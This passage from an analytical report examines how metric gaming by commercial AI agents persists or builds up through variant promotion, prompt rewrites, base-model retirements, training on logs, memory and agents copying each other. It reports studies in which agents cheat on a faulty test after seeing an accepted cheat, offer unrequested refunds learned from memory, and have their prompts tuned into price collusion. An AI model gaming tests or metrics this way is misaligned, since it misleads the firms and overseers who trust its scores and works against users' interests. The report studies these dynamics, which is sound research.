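The fourth premise is that later variants inherit the disposition, so the effects of successive promotions add up. This is an assumption of the pairwise model, in which every winner passes on its whole disposition. But a real agent has several parts, which firms replace at different times. A disposition that outlasts engineers' corrections can still disappear when they rewrite the prompt or switch to another model.

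### What a promoted variant passes on

| Part | How it can carry gaming forward | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions that produce the behavior, such as offering discounts on late orders | A rewrite |
| Tools and settings | The means to act, such as a discount tool with no upper limit | A redesign, or a provider dropping the setting |
| Base model | Habits from the lab's training | A switch to another model |
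| Evaluation suite | Test cases that count the behavior as correct | New test cases or a new metric |
| Logs and memory | Examples for later variants to imitate | A decision not to reuse them |

The next challenger is usually an edited copy of the winner, so it inherits whatever the engineer doesn't change. Even if the engineer rewrites the whole prompt, the agent still has the old discount tool and must pass the old tests.

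Providers sometimes stop the effects of successive promotions from adding up by accident. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's newer models reject custom values of temperature, a setting that controls how much an agent's answers vary. A firm that had tuned this setting must try to get the same behavior through the prompt.

Changing the metric alters what later tests reward but leaves the existing disposition in place. If a firm switches from scoring its negotiation agents on closing rate to scoring them on profit per attempted deal, the agent that concedes too much stays in use until a firmer challenger beats it. In the pairwise model, this change makes the correlation ρ negative. If ρ keeps the same magnitude, the new tests remove gaming as slowly as the old ones built it up.

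### How long a base model lasts

Six of the eight Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 lasted 12 to 16 months from the date in their name, and the other two lasted about two years. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 after 16 months and GPT-4.1 after 21. Google Cloud gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 16 months. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their company, Verint, has had to replace the models in its customer-service software roughly every 12 months.

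These are upper limits, since firms can switch earlier to get a better model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) counts five major releases from OpenAI in the first half of 2025. Some switches don't involve a promotion decision. Google Cloud offers model names that automatically point to the newest stable version, so a firm that uses one can get a new version without testing it.

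The table shows whether selection has time to overtake drift within a model's lifetime, assuming that a model lasts 14 months and is tested at the rates reported earlier. Selection needs about 6 tests to overtake drift in the strong case and 140 in the weak one.

| Rate of testing | Tests in 14 months | Time to reach 6 tests | Time to reach 140 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop, 12 a year | 14 | 6 months | 12 years |
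| HappyRobot's telecom test, repeated | 20 | 4 months | 8 years |
| Airbnb search | 190 | 2 weeks | 10 months |
| Fin | 1,150 | 2 days | 7 weeks |

Most firms would therefore have to replace the model long before selection overtook drift in the weak case. In the strong case, selection would overtake drift well before even the shop had to replace its model.

A complete reset limits the effect of selection but doesn't eliminate it. In the weak case, the shop's discount rate rises by 1.7 percentage points during each model's life and then falls back, so on average it is about 0.8 points too high. The peak eventually reaches 3.4 points if half of the accumulated gaming carries over at each switch, and 17 points if 90% does, although reaching 17 points would take decades.

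### What survives a change of model

Existing prompts often work well on a new model. Verint's system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was due for retirement. With the same prompt, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered about 13 percentage points more of Verint's own test questions correctly. Casey and colleagues also tried adapting the prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better overall than the old one. On Verint's questions, one tool's prompts reduced errors partly by making the model say "I don't know" about three times as often, so rewriting a prompt can also introduce new behavior.

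Tripathi and colleagues had a similar experience at Tursio, which sells software for searching company databases. Prompts that passed every test on GPT-4-32k passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Most of the failures they describe involved things the prompts had left unstated. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer implicit rules.

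Neither study measured gaming, but this pattern suggests which kinds would persist when the model changes. An explicit instruction to offer discounts on late orders would probably still work, and a more literal model might follow it more often. An unwritten habit, such as conceding whenever a customer sounds annoyed, could easily disappear because it depends on how a particular model interprets the prompt.

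An evaluation suite can bring back behavior that was lost when the model changed. Tursio's engineers rewrote the failing prompts until GPT-4.1 passed every test, and they built another set of 110 questions for future migrations. Casey and colleagues used the old model as their benchmark and dropped candidates they could not confidently show were more accurate. Both procedures make sense when the old agent was good. But if the shop's old agent earned high satisfaction scores by giving away discounts, a more careful replacement would look worse, and engineers might reject it or adjust its prompt until the discounts returned. A suite can also preserve corrections. OpenAI's sycophancy tests, for example, apply to later models as well as the one that caused the problem.

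Rewrites favor robust kinds of gaming over fragile ones. Harris describes an effect biologists call survival of the flattest, in which a lower-scoring design can outcompete a better one if its offspring lose less when they change. In a one-trait version of Harris's model, if a typical change is as large as the range over which a design works well, the design's lineage grows at only 62% of the rate it would achieve if offspring were exact copies. If the range is ten times as wide, the figure is 95%. A design with this wider range would outgrow the narrower one even if it scored 30% lower, by 0.67 (0.7 × 0.95) to 0.62.

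The formula describes large populations with random changes, so it applies only roughly when engineers deliberately edit a single incumbent. Still, a general eagerness to please can persist under almost any wording, whereas gaming that depends on one clever phrase is unlikely to last through many rewrites.

### Twenty small wins at Airbnb

Small gains in a metric add up. Airbnb's 250 search experiments together raised conversion, the share of visitors who book, by 6%. Kohavi and colleagues report that the average successful experiment added 0.3%, which implies that about 20 succeeded, or one in every 12 or 13. In *Ron Kohavi, PhD*, Kohavi values the improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue a year.

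If the 6% is a sum of the winners' measured leads, it is probably somewhat too high because of the winner's curse. Chou and colleagues point out that running more experiments doesn't remove this bias, which depends on the size of each experiment.

Airbnb's result shows that gains in the metric accumulated, but not that changes in any disposition did. The team picked all 20 changes because they raised conversion, so their effects on conversion were in the same direction, but their side effects may not have been. If some changes steered guests toward cheaper homes and others toward more expensive ones, those effects would mostly cancel out. They would accumulate only if steering guests in one direction tended to raise conversion, which is what a nonzero ρ means. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether it did.

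The pairwise model can estimate how 250 tests would affect gaming. In the weak case, a firm that required statistical significance would raise its agent's discount rate by about 7 points, and the effect of selection would by then be slightly larger than that of drift.

Gains can also run out. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes how one type of ranking model gave Airbnb one of its largest jumps in bookings. Many refinements succeeded after that, but then came long stretches of experiments with no effect, and the team responded by trying sweeping changes to the system. Engineers have more reason to replace a system once they can no longer improve it in small steps, so accumulating gains can eventually lead them to start over.

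### Web pages bred on live traffic

The clearest commercial example of accumulation comes from a company that bred web pages on purpose. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, describe Ascend, a product that evolves pages using real visitors. Their main case is a site that connects people with online education programs:

1. Designers listed nine elements of a search form, such as the background color and button text, with two to nine options each. This allowed 381,024 combinations.
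2. Ascend created 37 starting designs by changing one element of the existing page at a time.
3. It showed each design to a small number of visitors, around 2,000 in a typical setup, and dropped the worse half.
4. It made new designs by recombining the elements of successful ones and occasionally changing an element at random.

After 60 days, four generations, 111 designs and 599,008 visitor interactions, the best design had an estimated conversion rate of 8.22%, about 47% higher than the original's 5.61%. A separate A/B test with about 6,500 interactions measured a 43.5% improvement, so luck accounted for little of the gain. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports that Ascend has since been used on hundreds of web interfaces, usually beating the original within 10 to 20 generations. These accounts come from people who built the product, who may have chosen to feature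 an unusually successful case.

In this experiment, a visual trait built up along with the score. Early on, Ascend found that certain combinations of background and button colors worked well, and many later designs built on them. The best designs all had bright backgrounds. The company's designers would probably not have chosen this look themselves, since they nicknamed the system "the ugly widget generator".

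The winning pages also replaced the button text "Request Info" with phrases such as "Get Started". People who click "Get Started" may be less interested in a course than people who request information. If so, some of the gain came from gaming the click metric, but this can't be checked because the study didn't measure enrollments.

Ascend had several advantages over a typical firm with an AI agent. It tested many designs at once and copied their elements exactly. Real differences were also large compared with the noise. With 2,000 visitors, the standard error of a 5.6% conversion rate is about half a point, while the winner led by 2.6 points. The process took two months, much less than the life of a base model. A firm with enough traffic could breed prompts the same way.

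A later version, which Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Ascend by Evolv*, strengthened inheritance further by using the parents' conversion rates to improve its estimate of a new design's rate. This makes estimates more accurate on average, but a parent's lucky score can also help its offspring survive.

Prompts can also accumulate a strategy. Over the three rounds of rewriting in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, the pricing agents' prompts came to include instructions to keep a stable price gap between the sellers and avoid identical prices. The procedure was designed to build on the latest prompt each time, and it never chose between competing prompts.

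### Training on the winner's logs

One promotion can affect many training updates if the next agent is trained on deployment logs, because the promoted agent gets all the traffic and so produces all the new logs. If a shop handles 10,000 sessions a month and trains its next agent on them in batches of 32, one promotion shapes about 300 gradient updates per month of logs.

The promotion itself still carries at most one bit of information, and plain imitation preserves the promoted agent's habits without strengthening them. If the agent gave discounts in 14% of sessions, a model that copied its logs perfectly would also give them in 14%. But training puts the habit into the model's weights, where an engineer can't simply delete it the way they could delete a line in a prompt.

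Filtering the logs by score strengthens the habit. Suppose 60% of sessions with a discount get a high rating, compared with 40% of the others, and the shop trains only on highly rated sessions. Discounts then appear in 20% of the training examples. If each new model copies its examples exactly and the shop repeats the process, the rate rises to 27% and then 35%. Promotion determines which habits the process starts from, but the increase would also happen at a firm that promoted variants by coin toss, because the filter selects among sessions, not variants.

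When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it, but a firm that has kept its logs can train a replacement on them. From January 6, 2027, customers can no longer start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, though firms can still train open models themselves.

An agent can also learn from past sessions without training, by looking them up in a memory. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with records of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one example, a service agent whose refunds had earned good feedback began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of cases, leading models acted on what had worked before, against the interests of users or the firm. The researchers designed the records to elicit this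 behavior, so ordinary logs would probably cause it less often.

Shao and colleagues also tracked models that wrote coding problems for themselves and learned from solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models' answers to harmful requests became steadily less safe, although the training had nothing to do with such requests. The experiment shows that side effects of repeated training can accumulate, though it did not measure commercial gaming.

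### Copying without promotion

Agents can also learn to game tests from one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed, and told them not to write code just to satisfy particular tests. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, 4% when they saw only honest work, and 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record.

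Cheating spread here without promotion. Every agent kept the same weights, and nobody retired the honest agents or gave more work to those that cheated. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero because no variant's share of the traffic changes, so the entire increase in cheating is in the transmission term. A firm that promoted variants at random would see the same spread if its agents shared their work.

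Copying could still help gaming persist from one variant to the next if the new variant can see the old one's work. Vaid's results suggest that a summary of that work is not enough to pass the behavior on. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates for the same two conditions were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether cheats stored in a shared memory or used as training data would have lasting effects.

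Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. A firm that rejects a cheating challenger but leaves its sessions in a shared log could therefore spread the habit of a variant it never promoted. The base model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

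Copying can also hide gaming from an A/B test. Suppose a challenger and an incumbent read the same record of past work, and at first the challenger games the metric in 40% of sessions and the incumbent in 10%. If the incumbent copies the challenger through that record until it also games in 40% of sessions, the test no longer shows any difference due to gaming. The firm may then reject the challenger and keep an incumbent that games four times as often as before.
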